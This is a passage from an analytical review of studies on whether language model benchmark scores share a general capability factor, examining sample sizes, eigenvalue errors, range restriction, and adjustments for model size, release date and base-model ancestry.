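The periods also differ in length, with period II lasting 13 months and period III only six. If releases were spread evenly and MATH scores rose at 34 points a year, the trend alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 10.6 points in period II and 4.9 in period III. Part of the 92% could be the same inflation that the adjustment removes from the full sample. But release date is probably not the main source of the spread in period II, since GPT-4, released at the start of the period, scored far above Llama 2 70B Chat, released four months later. A fair comparison would need cohorts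 of equal length with a similar mix of strong and weak models.

### How much of the decline chance could explain

Krakauer says that the second eigenvalue exceeds 1, the Kaiser threshold for keeping a component, in periods I and IV. The published values are 1.24 and 1.88, but 1.24 is impossible because the eigenvalues for four benchmarks add up to 4, and a first component with 79% of the variance leaves only 0.84 for all the others.

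The likely explanation is that the software divided by the number of models, n, when standardising the scores, but by n − 1 when calculating the variances. This multiplies every eigenvalue by n/(n − 1). Reversing it gives 0.83 for period I and 1.41 for period IV. It also changes the values for periods II and III from 0.28 and 0.49 to 0.24 and 0.42, which match the paper's appendix. Only period IV then has a second eigenvalue above 1. The error doesn't affect the shares, because it scales every eigenvalue by the same factor.

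Krakauer's parallel analysis supported only one component in all seven combinations of models and benchmarks. Krakauer shuffled each benchmark's scores 10,000 times to estimate the eigenvalues that chance would produce, and only the first eigenvalue of the real scores exceeded the resulting threshold each time.

| Sample, four benchmarks | First eigenvalue (threshold) | Second eigenvalue (threshold) |
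|---|---|---|
| All 22 models | 3.73 (1.81) | 0.16 (1.30) |
| Period II, 8 models | 3.66 (2.44) | 0.24 (1.48) |
| Period III, 7 models | 3.21 (2.56) | 0.42 (1.51) |

He could not apply the method to period IV, which has only as many models as benchmarks. But the threshold for period III, an eigenvalue of 2.56, is 64% of the total variance, the same as the first component's share in period IV. Chance produces even larger first components with period IV's four models than with period III's seven. The period IV scores therefore cannot establish that a general factor exists among those models, let alone that it has weakened.

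A first component can shrink without a second one becoming significant, so the decline also needs a direct test. One option is to compare the average correlations in periods II and III using Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). The transformed values are approximately normal, with a standard error of 1/√(n − 3). The correlations of 0.90 and 0.73 become 1.47 and 0.93, a difference of 0.54 with a standard error of √(1/5 + 1/4), or 0.67. If the true correlations were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 42% of the time.

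This calculation treats each average as a single correlation, although it combines the correlations for six pairs of benchmarks. Averaging reduces the error less than it would if the six correlations were independent, because all six come from the same few models. If every pair had the same true correlation and the scores were normally distributed, the standard error would fall to about 0.52, and the difference would still be only about one standard error. The five-benchmark result is equally uncertain.

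The estimated drop to 0.43 in period IV is larger, but that figure comes from only four models and has a 95% interval from −0.91 to 0.98. A researcher would need roughly 35 models with complete scores in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.90 to 0.73.

The period IV sample is also old. Krakauer's matrix extends to December 2025, but two of the sample's four models, o1-preview and DeepSeek V3, date from 2024, so at most two date from 2025. The prominent later models in the matrix mostly lack scores on the old benchmarks. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about how abilities vary together among models from the rest of 2025, and none about models from 2026.

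### Narrower ability and easier tests

The fall in the correlations may not mean that laboratories specialised, even if it is more than chance. Range restriction alone could lower the correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 if the spread of general ability were 45% smaller in period III than in period II. For the correlation to fall to 0.43 in period IV, the spread would have to be 71% smaller than in period II, which would shrink the standard deviation of the benchmark scores by 58%.

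Krakauer's factor scores suggest that the range did narrow. He rescaled them so that the weakest of the 19 models scores 0 and the strongest scores 100. In period II, Llama 2 70B Chat scores 0 and GPT-4 scores 58, so the range is at least 58 points. Period III could have as wide a range only if one of its models scored 42 or below, and GPT-4o, from that period, scores 86. Two of the four models in period IV, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, score 100.

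Saturation probably contributes too. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 59% in period II to 80% in period III. GPQA Diamond was the hardest of the five for these models, so the other four must have averaged more than 80%. The curve Krakauer fitted to record MMLU scores levels off at 94%.

HumanEval is especially vulnerable because it has only 164 problems. At an average score of 60%, the random error is about 3.8 points. If models' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, real differences account for 94% of the variance in scores. At an average of 90%, the random error is 2.3 points. If the true standard deviation has shrunk to 3 points, real differences account for only 62% of the variance. HumanEval's correlation with a perfectly measured benchmark would then drop from 0.87 to 0.71, even if the true scores correlated at 0.90 throughout.

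GSM8K has 1,319 test problems and MMLU about 14,000, so this kind of error is small for both. Differences in test procedure matter more. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) notes that repeated runs with identical instructions can differ by one to three points, and that changing the evaluation software can move a score by more than five points. Krakauer's scores come from many developers who used different procedures. When most models score above 85%, this variation can be as large as the real differences between them.

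The standard deviations of the scores could help distinguish between these explanations, because range restriction alone would have reduced them by about 39% between periods II and III. Krakauer's period tables report correlations and eigenvalues but not standard deviations. Specialisation remains possible, but the published results can be explained without it.

### Larger samples divided by release date

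Kang and Lee (2026), in *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks*, compared far larger cohorts. They took scores for 265 models that accept both images and text from the public OpenVLM leaderboard. They divided the models into three groups by release date, which they inferred from the models' names, and calculated how much of the variance in each group's scores the five largest components explained.

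| Release date | Models | Benchmarks | Five largest components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2024 | 73 | 14 | 88.8% |
| June to December 2024 | 114 | 14 | 88.1% |
| From January 2025 | 78 | 13 | 86.0% |

The combined share of the first five components falls by less than three percentage points. The last group has one fewer benchmark, which alone would have raised the total slightly, so there may be a small real decline. But the first component's share could have fallen much more if the shares of the next four had risen to offset the drop.

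Ok and colleagues also report a participation ratio that rises from 7.2 to 8.1. This must be a different measure from the effective dimensionality used for the other studies, which is at most 6.3 when five components account for 88.8% of the variance, so the two sets of numbers are not comparable.

Another of their results suggests newer models' scores still have a lot in common. From fourteen benchmarks, they chose the five whose average best reproduced the ranking of 132 older models on the full set. On 55 newer models, the same five reproduced the overall ranking with a rank correlation of 0.989. If the benchmarks were unrelated and every model had complete scores, the average of five would correlate at only about 0.60 with the average of fourteen. A correlation as high as 0.989 would be surprising if the benchmarks had largely stopped correlating with one another, though it doesn't measure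 the size of the general factor.

To test something similar, Wang divided a twelve-benchmark battery into four groups by date. For each group, an algorithm picked the benchmarks that together captured the most variance. The selection from one group retained 93 to 97% of its coverage in the others. This is some evidence of stability, but the test is easy to pass, because random selections of seven benchmarks preserved the model ranking about as well as the algorithm's. Wang's main results do not include the first component's share for each group, which would be a more direct comparison.

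Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested whether patterns learned from older models could predict the scores of newer ones. Their matrix has 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23% of the cells filled. For each of 27 newly released models, they used five of its scores and data from before its release to predict the rest. The median error was 4.8 points, close to the 4.6 points in their main test, which did not separate models by date. When they held out newer models as a group, two dimensions gave the best predictions, as in the full dataset.

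These results count against a large change in how benchmarks relate to one another. They are weaker evidence about the general factor's share, because a method that uses two dimensions can predict well even if the second dimension has become more important. The prediction errors also depend on how widely the new models' scores vary.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.72 between SWE-bench Verified and GPQA Diamond scores across 34 models released from June 2024 to March 2026. It does not compare this correlation over time. Only five of the models were released before 2025, and the coding scores of those five cover a narrow range.

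### What broad samples can rule out

Studies that mix models from several years show no clear decline. Studies from 2024 put the general factor at 66 to 80% of total variance, and in 2026 Zhu found 79% and Haznitrama and colleagues found 75%. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report 90.4% for 42 models on four benchmarks, but they apparently centred the scores without standardising them, so this figure is not fully comparable with the others. In smaller subsets of their data with no missing scores, covering six to eleven models, the share was 78 to 90%.

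Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower share, about half, but it uses a different collection of benchmarks, so it does not establish a decline either. The weights on its first component are all positive and fairly similar. Studies disagree on the number of factors, which the *ADELE technical blog* attributes partly to changes in the models sampled and partly to test batteries that cover too few cognitive tasks.

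Together, the broad samples make it unlikely that, across models ranging from weak to strong, the general factor has disappeared or its share has fallen to the 40 to 60% typical of human tests. The matrix in Zeng and Papailiopoulos is helpful because it is weighted towards recent releases and contains 51 reasoning models. But it also includes models as small as one billion parameters, and such a wide range of ability keeps correlations high.

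Broad samples cannot rule out a decline among models released at about the same time. Across Krakauer's 22 models, the factor's share was 93% when all periods were pooled, but only 64% in the last period. Several of the largest samples also leave out recent models. According to Kearns, the second Open LLM Leaderboard stopped accepting models on 13 March 2025, so analyses of its 4,576 models exclude later releases.

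### The thin evidence from before 2023

The reported rise in the general factor's share is even less certain than the fall. Krakauer's period I covers four years but has only three models with complete scores. Fisher's formula gives no standard error for three models, because it divides by the square root of n − 3, which is zero. If scores were normally distributed and the four benchmarks were unrelated, three models would still produce a first component with about 72% of the variance on average, and with 79% or more about a quarter of the time.

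The positive correlations in period I are harder to explain by chance, because unrelated benchmarks would give an average correlation of 0.72 or higher only about 3% of the time. Some general factor probably existed already, but three models are too few to tell whether it was smaller than in period II.

Burnell and colleagues' study of 29 models from 2020 to early 2023 provides better evidence. Their first component explained at least 58% of the variance, compared with 92% in Krakauer's period II. A difference in tasks could account for much of this apparent steep rise, because Burnell and colleagues' 27 tasks included sentiment analysis and text prediction, not just knowledge, mathematics and programming.

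A more reliable comparison would test old and new models on the same benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues already have scores for some openly available models from 2021 and 2022, and researchers could still run many of these on recent benchmarks. Only benchmarks on which neither cohort scores near zero or the maximum could show whether the general factor's share rose before 2023.

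## How much of the factor comes from newer and larger models being better at everything?

Language models improve with size and over time, so a sample of models of different sizes or ages will show positive correlations even between unrelated abilities. When researchers controlled for size or release date, the general factor shrank but did not disappear. It is hard to say how much of the factor was an artefact, because these adjustments also remove real differences in general ability.

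### How a shared trend creates a correlation

Suppose mathematics and writing are unrelated abilities, each measured by one benchmark. Among models released in the same year, scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the correlation between the two benchmarks is zero. But developers work on both abilities, so the average score on each benchmark rises by 15 points a year, from 30% to 75% over four equally large yearly cohorts.

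Within each year, both benchmarks have a variance of 100. Pooling the four years adds the variance of the yearly averages, which is 281. The two averages rise in step, so 281 is also the covariance between the benchmarks. The pooled correlation is 281/381, or 0.74. A slower trend produces a weaker correlation:

| Average gain per year | Correlation | First component's share, four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
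| 0 points | 0 | 25% |
| 5 points | 0.24 | 43% |
| 10 points | 0.56 | 67% |
| 15 points | 0.74 | 80% |

With the steepest trend, four unrelated abilities produce a first component as large as those in many published analyses.

Date adjustment removes such a trend. If two benchmarks correlate with each other at r, and with date at a and b, the adjusted scores correlate at

(r − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

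In the example, a and b are both √0.74, so ab equals r and the adjusted correlation is zero, as it should be.

But a very different history would produce the same scores. Both benchmarks could depend on one general ability, which rises every year because developers find better data and training methods. Models released in the same year would have the same general ability and differ only in benchmark-specific ways. The correlation would again be 0.74, and adjusting for release date would again reduce it to zero, even though the general ability was real. As Zhu points out, later models come with newer data, algorithms and training, so the part of the scores that varies with release date includes real progress.

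The adjusted correlation therefore answers a narrower question, which is whether a model that beats others of the same date on one benchmark tends to beat them on the rest too. Even a fully real general factor should look smaller by this measure, because the adjustment narrows the range of ability. If date or size explains a fraction q of the general factor's variance, and affects scores only through that factor, the range restriction formula gives

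adjusted r = r(1 − q) / (r(1 − q) + 1 − r).

This is a useful baseline for the studies of real models. A real general ability that grows with model size or time would produce a drop about this large. A much larger drop would suggest that unrelated abilities had been rising in parallel.

### Model size

Kearns studied 4,395 models from the second Open LLM Leaderboard, using their scores on 19 subtasks of BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm, parsing logical formulas and tracking objects as people swap them. The average rank correlation between subtasks was 0.64.

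For each subtask, Kearns fitted a scaling law, a curve that predicts the score from the model's number of parameters, n:

expected score = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−α(log n − β))).

Here c is the score from random guessing, β is the size at which models reach the midpoint between that score and a perfect one, and α is the steepness of the curve. The share of variance explained by size ranged from 12% on a puzzle about who is lying to 52% on a task that involves recognising humorous edits of names.

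After Kearns subtracted these predictions, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. The first eigenvalue fell from 11.70 to 9.34, or from 62% to 49% of the total variance across the 19 subtasks, so most of the general factor remained.

The size of the drop is also close to the baseline. In a five-factor analysis of the raw scores, the largest factor carried 72% of the common variance, and size explained 47% of the differences between models on it. Putting r = 0.64 and q = 0.47 into the formula gives 0.48, the value Kearns found. The drop therefore gives no reason to call the factor an artefact, though it does not prove that size works through a single general ability, since separate effects on each subtask could produce the same average.

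Kearns takes the opposite view, that the dominant factor is largely a stand-in for size. He proposes a structured capabilities model, in which size influences a model's capabilities and the capabilities influence its scores:

capability = weight × log n + remainder

transformed score = (loadings × capabilities) + error.

The transformation corrects for guessing, and it converts scores to log-odds because they follow an S-shaped curve as models grow. The remainder accounts for differences in capability between models of the same size, and the error term accounts for quirks of individual subtasks.

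He compared versions with and without the transformation, and with and without size. Three of the four show what happened to the dominant factor:

| Scores | Size included | Largest factors, share of common variance | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% | 0.088 |
| Log-odds | No | 41%, 37%, 14% | 0.062 |
| Log-odds | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% | 0.068 |

The comparison doesn't show that the dominant factor was a proxy for size. That factor split into smaller factors when the scores were converted to log-odds, before size was added to the analysis, and adding size barely changed the factors' shares of the variance. The factors were also allowed to correlate, so much of the general tendency could have moved into the correlations between them.

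Including size improved the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which measures fit with a penalty for extra parameters, but slightly worsened the RMSEA, where lower is better. The AIC improvement only shows that a model's size helps to predict its scores, which would also be true if larger models simply had more general ability.

Kearns also compared the structured model with the method of Ruan and colleagues, which uses principal components as capabilities. He left out one subtask at a time, estimated capabilities from the other 18, and fitted their relationship to the omitted subtask on the lowest 80% of its scores. He then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error, in transformed units, was 1.16 for the structured model and 1.47 for principal components.

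That advantage is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and 70% of it comes from one subtask, about the timing of events. The comparison with a prediction from size alone, which had an average error of 3.56, is more informative. Scores on the other subtasks evidently contain a great deal of information about a model's ability beyond its parameter count.

Other studies also find that model size is an important but incomplete explanation. According to Kearns, size explains about a quarter of the variance in Ilić and Gignac's general factor. Burnell and colleagues' comprehension factor correlates at 0.70 with the logarithm of parameter count.

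### Release date

Developers of the leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. Zhu used a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. It included 421 configurations with scores on enough benchmarks to qualify, but the main analyses used only the 96 with complete scores. Artificial Analysis runs every test itself with the same software, which avoids the mixture of procedures in Krakauer's data.

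Zhu fixed four hypotheses and their thresholds before the analysis. The plan dates from 59 minutes before the snapshot, according to Zhu's own file records and not an independent registry. One hypothesis was that the leading factor would carry more than half of the common variance, and it carried 74.5%. Another was that release date would explain at least 30% of that factor and that adjusting for date would lower the factor's share by at least 15 percentage points.

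Release date explained 50.5% of the variance in the factor. Adjusting for it lowered the factor's share of common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, a drop of 14.9 points. The second hypothesis predicted a drop of at least 15 points, so it narrowly failed. The miss matters little, because Zhu chose the threshold after misreading Kearns's figures of 72% and 41% as the effect of a correction for model size. Zhu reports the mistake but did not change the threshold.

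The uncertainty is a bigger problem. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to +32.7 points, so the data are compatible with a slight rise in the factor's share of the common variance or a fall of about 33 points. The evidence that a general factor remains is stronger. Parallel analysis still supported one factor after the adjustment, and when Zhu extracted three anyway, two of the three pairs of factors correlated at 0.67 and 0.72.

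Zhu repeated the analysis with one row per model, keeping only the reasoning setting with the highest overall index. The first factor's share was now 90.2%, and adjusting for date lowered it by 24.1 points to 66.1%. The new sample has 89 rows, all of which must be among the original 96. Removing seven rows is unlikely to have changed the relations between benchmarks enough to raise the share by 16 points, so the increase is not good evidence that including several settings of the same model had obscured a much stronger general factor.

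A more likely reason is that the 74.5% depends on how the analysis placed its axes. The squared loadings on the second factor sum to 2.34, but the second eigenvalue of the whole correlation matrix is only 0.91. No component uncorrelated with the first principal component can have a variance above 0.91, so the second factor must contain part of the general tendency.

Rotating the axes so that the first factor explains as much common variance as possible gives an estimate of its correct size. The other two factors could then explain at most 0.91 each, which leaves the first with at least 8.63 of the 10.45 that all three explain together. It cannot exceed the first eigenvalue, 9.53. If the three factors reproduce the correlations closely, the first one's share of common variance is therefore between 83 and 91%. The 90.2% falls in this range, and Zhu's 91.8% from log-odds scores is just above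 it. The original 74.5% is well below it, and the adjusted shares could have the same problem.

The first principal component, which carries 79.4% of total variance before adjustment, does not depend on such a choice of axes. If the general factor is real, the baseline formula with q = 0.505 suggests that adjustment would lower the average correlation from about 0.78 to 0.63 and the first component's share to about 66%. Krakauer found the same 13-point drop in his much smaller dataset. Zhu reports the adjusted share only as a share of common variance, so the estimate remains untested.

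The adjustment may also remove too little. It assumes that scores rise at a constant rate, so any speeding up or slowing down stays in the residuals. Developers release small and large models at the same time, and adjusting for date doesn't remove the differences between them. Some of the remaining factor is probably due to size.

Zhu checked this for 58 models with published estimates of training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Adjusting for date alone lowered the first factor's share by 16.5 points, but adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by only 9.3 points. Zhu suggests that date and compute split the variance they share, since later models are also larger. Splitting that variance changes the two regression coefficients but not the residuals, so it can't be the whole explanation. Because the share is a ratio, adding compute can raise it if compute explains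 more of the second and third factors than of the first. With 58 models and unstable axes, the difference could also be noise.

### Can one number predict the other benchmarks?

A general factor should help predict a benchmark that played no part in estimating it. Zhu tested this on four economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or require an agent to use tools over many steps. Zhu predicted models' scores on each one from the other eleven benchmarks, estimating the factors separately in each training sample so that the models used for testing could not influence them.

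The table shows how much of the variance in the economic benchmarks each set of predictors explained.

| Predictors | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Release timing and size | 46% |
| Mean of the other eleven scores | 77% |
| First factor alone | 11% |
| Three factors | 81% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model, such as date | 80% |

A model's mean score is a far better predictor than its release date and size, so what the benchmarks share reflects more than how new and how large a model is. Adding release date and size does not improve the prediction once the three factors are known.

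Three factors predict slightly better than the mean. With ridge regression, a linear method that keeps its weights small, they reduced the squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), about a sixth of the error that the mean left. Each benchmark is scaled to have a variance of 1. The improvement was at least as large on the eight other benchmarks, averaging 0.048. The battery therefore contains some structure that a single number doesn't capture, but this structure is not specific to the economic benchmarks. In a separate test that adjusted for date, Zhu also found no distinct economic factor, because parallel analysis kept only one factor.

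The 11% is puzzling because, if one factor dominates the battery, it should predict about as well as the mean score, which is itself a rough estimate of that factor. The cause is probably how Zhu calculated the factor scores. Zhu rotated three factors and let them correlate, but left those correlations out of the formula for the scores. A model's score on the first factor therefore reflects only the part of that factor that the other two do not share.

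With two factors that correlate at 0.7, this score is proportional to

first factor − 0.7 × second factor.

A model that is two standard deviations above average on both factors scores 2 − 1.4, or 0.6. A model that is one standard deviation above average on the first factor and average on the second scores 1.0, so it ranks higher even though it is weaker overall. The formula removes most of the advantage a model gets from being good at everything. Zhu does not offer this explanation, but it follows from the published formula, and it means that the 11% does not measure how well a general factor predicts.

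It may also explain why the advantage of three factors depends on the prediction method. With random forests and gradient boosting, which combine many decision trees, the three factors did worse than the mean on all four economic benchmarks, and the squared error rose by 0.23 and 0.18. A linear method can recover the general tendency by adding the three scores together. A decision tree splits the data on one score at a time, so it needs many splits to approximate a sum, and 96 models are too few for that. Even with only the mean, the tree methods were less accurate than ridge regression. The reversal is therefore weak evidence against additional structure, but the original gain was also small.

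### Models that share an ancestor

Many entries on public leaderboards are fine-tuned versions of the same few base models. They inherit most of their abilities, so counting them as separate observations makes correlations look more certain than they are.

Suppose a leaderboard has 1,000 entries, 100 fine-tuned from each of ten base models, and the base model determines half the variance in every score. If two benchmarks are unrelated, their measured correlation will vary from sample to sample as much as it would with 39 independent models. The 95% margin of error around zero is then about 0.32, compared with 0.06 for 1,000 independent models. The thousands of models in Kearns's sample therefore provide much less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

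Differences between base models can also create correlations between benchmark scores that remain after adjusting for size. *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues, 2025) lists average scores for two base models of similar size, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen scores higher on five of the six benchmarks, including 54% to 46% on BBH and 23% to 5% on competition mathematics. Hundreds of fine-tuned models inherit such differences, which probably explain part of the average correlation of 0.48 that remained after Kearns removed the effect of size.

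Jin and colleagues controlled for which base model each entry was built from. They used names and technical details to match 3,360 of the leaderboard's 4,576 entries to a base model, then ran a separate principal component analysis on the entries built from each of the eight most common base models. Across the whole leaderboard, the first component accounted for 76% of the variance.

| Base model | First component among its descendants |
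|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% |
| Qwen2-7B | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 71% |
| Mistral-7B | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 63% |

These shares also average 76%, but that does not show that ancestry contributes nothing to the general factor. A large first component is a general factor only if every benchmark loads on it in the same direction, and fine-tuning does not improve every benchmark. Jin and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning raises scores by 13.9 points on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, and by 3.7 points on competition mathematics, but lowers them by 4.4 points on MMLU-Pro, 2.2 on graduate-level science and 0.9 on BBH. They warn that these are true effects only if people fine-tune different base models for similar purposes, which is doubtful.

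Among the descendants of one base model, the first component could therefore mostly measure how much instruction tuning each has had. This is especially likely if the analysis did not standardise the scores, because IFEval scores vary so much. Instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B average 53% on IFEval, against 12% for the base model, while their scores on graduate-level science differ by only three points. The percentages alone cannot show that a general factor survives within each family.

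Jin and colleagues looked for a causal order among capabilities. They assumed that a few hidden capabilities determine benchmark scores in the same way for every base model, and that some of these capabilities influence others. Their method first separates each family's scores into statistically independent sources, then searches for one set of capabilities, in a fixed order, that can reproduce the sources in all the families.

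An analysis of over 1,500 descendants of four Llama and Qwen base models found three capabilities. General reasoning, which is closest to BBH and MMLU-Pro, influences instruction following, which in turn influences mathematics. In this account, the general factor is one ability that influences the others, and it depends mainly on the base model's original training. Training compute explained 57% of the variance in BBH scores and 60% in MMLU-Pro scores, but only 36% in IFEval scores.

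The evidence for the causal order is mixed. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on about 500 instruction-following examples and checked whether mathematics improved too. Mathematics scores rose from 23 to 28% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 29 to 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, but stayed at 5% for Llama-3-8B and fell from 13 to 12% for Gemma-2-9B. The Llama and Gemma models improved far more than the Qwen models at following instructions, so the link between the two skills may be specific to Qwen.

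The general capability was also the least stable of the three. When Jin and colleagues expanded the analysis from four model families to six by adding two smaller base models, instruction following and mathematics stayed much the same, but the general capability became a trade-off between reasoning and instruction following. This instability makes it a poor candidate for the cause of the general factor.

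Ancestry also matters for comparisons over time. Jin and colleagues grouped the leaderboard's entries by upload year and found that the three leading components spanned nearly the same space in 2022 as in 2023, and in 2024 as in 2025, but that the space changed clearly between 2023 and 2024. They relate this change to earlier research suggesting that developers increasingly trained on material resembling the benchmarks after November 2023. But the popular base models also changed over these years, and that could have caused the change. When models were grouped by size and amount of training data, an apparent difference between groups turned out to depend on which base models each group contained. The finding also concerns the three components together, so the first could have stayed the same while the others changed.

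### How much remains after each adjustment

| Adjustment | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (Kearns) | Average correlation | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Size (Kearns) | First eigenvalue, share of total variance | 62% | 49% |
| Date, 96 configurations (Zhu) | First of three factors, share of common variance | 74.5% | 59.6% |
| Date, one row per model (Zhu) | First of three factors, share of common variance | 90.2% | 66.1% |
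| Base model (Jin and colleagues) | First component, share of variance | 76% | 63 to 91% |

About four fifths of the first component remains after adjusting for size, and a similar or slightly smaller fraction of the first factor remains after adjusting for date. The size result is more reliable because Zhu's interval for the date result is so wide. The ancestry result isn't comparable, since the component that remains within a family may no longer be general.

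The reductions cannot be added together, because newer models are often larger and descend from newer base models. An analysis that removed all three influences would need many independently trained models with known dates and training compute. Zhu's 58 models come closest, but they are too few to give a reliable answer.

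## Have the correlations between mathematics, coding, knowledge and agent tasks changed?

Benchmarks from different domains typically correlate at about 0.7, but the comparisons over time include too few models to show whether that figure has risen or fallen. Recent reports of models that are much better at mathematics than at coding do not settle the question either, because average scores in two domains can differ widely even when the scores correlate perfectly.

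### How closely the domains correlate

Epoch AI collects benchmark results from its own tests, public leaderboards and developers' reports. For each pair of benchmarks it calculates a rank correlation, which compares the order of the models instead of their scores. Across 17 benchmarks, the median is 0.73. Epoch AI sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and a remainder, and found a median of 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. (Its notes on method swap the last two figures, apparently by mistake, and count 15 benchmarks.)

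The correlations of 0.79 within a domain and 0.68 between domains are close to the 0.80 and 0.64 in the invented battery of three mathematics and three coding benchmarks. If all benchmarks had equal loadings, a general factor would account for 68% of each benchmark's variance and a domain factor for 11%, and the other 21% would be specific to the benchmark. This is only a rough estimate, because medians of rank correlations do not have to fit any factor model. But two of the three pairs of Zhu's factors correlate at a similar level, about 0.7, even after adjustment for date.

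Epoch AI warns that the individual correlations depend on which models took which tests. It kept benchmarks only if every pair had at least five models in common, so some correlations are based on very few models. Each pair also covers a different span of release dates. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test will rank those two models the same way. Fiction.liveBench, which tests understanding of long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, which are much closer in ability.

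Comparing old benchmark pairs with new ones could therefore show a decline in correlation solely because of their dates. The risk is greatest for agent tasks, because many agent benchmarks are recent and have no results from weak early models.

### Agent tasks in Epoch AI's component analysis

In 2025, Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on the data behind its general index. The analysis covered benchmarks created in 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores, using the best result for models with several reasoning settings. Epoch AI then converted the scores to log-odds and filled in each missing score with a weighted average from the five most similar models.

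The first component captured about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks account for 80% of its squared weights, and they include graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), programming (Aider polyglot, SWE-bench Verified) and very hard mathematics (FrontierMath). Their weights range only from 0.19 to 0.30, so no single domain dominates.

The second component was borderline in the parallel analysis. Its largest weights contrast agent tasks with vision and mathematics:

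| Benchmark | Task | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Simulated office work | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | 0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Playing a factory-building game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting motion in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

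The five models that score highest on this component are all Anthropic's Claude models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4. The five lowest all come from OpenAI and include GPT-5 and the far weaker GPT-4o-mini, so the component does not measure overall strength. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" and thinks it reflects Anthropic's focus on agentic coding.

That reading is plausible, but if it is right, the component is weak evidence that agent tasks and mathematics are separate abilities in models generally. Successive models from one developer share data and training methods, so ten models from two developers amount to far fewer than ten independent cases. Epoch AI's method of filling in missing scores probably strengthened the contrast too. The models most similar to a Claude model are often other Claude models, and copying scores from them makes the family look more uniform than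 it is.

Of the seven benchmarks in the table, only FrontierMath Tier 4 is also among the twelve with the largest weights on the first component. The computer-use and vision benchmarks must therefore each have a weight of 0.19 or less. They may depend less on whatever the other benchmarks share, which would fit the modest first component that Krsteski and colleagues found across groups of agent benchmarks. Missing scores could also have lowered the weights.

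*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) also separates agent tasks from knowledge. Long tasks such as those in SWE-Bench Pro and the Remote Labor Index define its agent axis, while GPQA's science questions and FrontierMath fall on another. But these axes depend on its priors. It also fits models from all years together, so, like Epoch AI's analysis, it cannot show whether or when the correlation between the two kinds of task weakened.

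### What remains after removing the first component

Krakauer compares individual pairs of benchmarks across release periods. For each period, he removed that period's first component from the scores, then correlated the residuals, the part of each score that the component does not account for. Between periods II and III, the residual correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from +0.92 to +0.13. The residual correlation between GSM8K and GPQA Diamond barely changed, from −0.74 to −0.77.

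Krakauer infers two clusters beneath the general factor, one for reasoning (MATH and GPQA Diamond) and one for execution (GSM8K and HumanEval). He interprets the negative correlations between the clusters as a lasting trade-off, and the fall for MATH and GPQA Diamond as a sign that laboratories had begun to specialise.

However, removing a first component forces some of the remaining correlations to be negative. The residual for benchmark j is

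residual = standardised score − weight × component.

The component is the weighted sum of a model's scores, and the squared weights add up to 1. It follows that the weighted sum of the residuals is zero for every model. Krakauer's five weights are nearly equal, so each model's five residuals nearly cancel. A model that exceeds its general level on GSM8K has to fall short by about the same total on the other four benchmarks. If K residuals cancel exactly and vary equally, their correlations average

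−1 / (K − 1),

which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. Krakauer's average across all 19 models is −0.24.

Removing the first component can make mathematics and coding scores correlate negatively even when there is no trade-off between them. The battery of three mathematics and three coding benchmarks has no built-in trade-off, and its benchmarks correlate at 0.80 within each subject and 0.64 between subjects. After the first component is removed, the mathematics benchmarks correlate with the coding benchmarks at −0.46.

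A negative residual correlation therefore means that models scoring above their own general level on one benchmark tend to score below it on the other. It does not mean that progress on one lowers scores on the other. The date-adjusted scores are a better guide to trade-offs, because the adjustment does not force any correlation to be negative. GSM8K and GPQA Diamond have the weakest correlation in these scores, but it is still +0.47. A model that does better than expected for its release date in school mathematics usually does so in science as well.

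Krakauer also argues that the trade-offs are genuine because they recur. Among four benchmarks, the residual correlations of four of the six pairs kept the same sign in periods II and III. With four benchmarks, these correlations are forced to average −0.33. If the residuals were otherwise pure noise, each pair would correlate negatively a little over three quarters of the time in samples of eight and seven models, so about four of the six pairs would match by chance.

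The two clusters may well be real, since the residual correlations within them (+0.59 and +0.53 across all 19 models) are far above −0.25. The date-adjusted correlations also support them, at 0.86 for MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.90 for GSM8K and HumanEval. The reason for the split is less clear. GSM8K and HumanEval are easier, and scores on them rise early and then flatten, while MATH and GPQA Diamond separate stronger models. Similar difficulty alone would make benchmarks correlate more closely, even if all of them measured the same ability.

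### How the ordinary correlations moved

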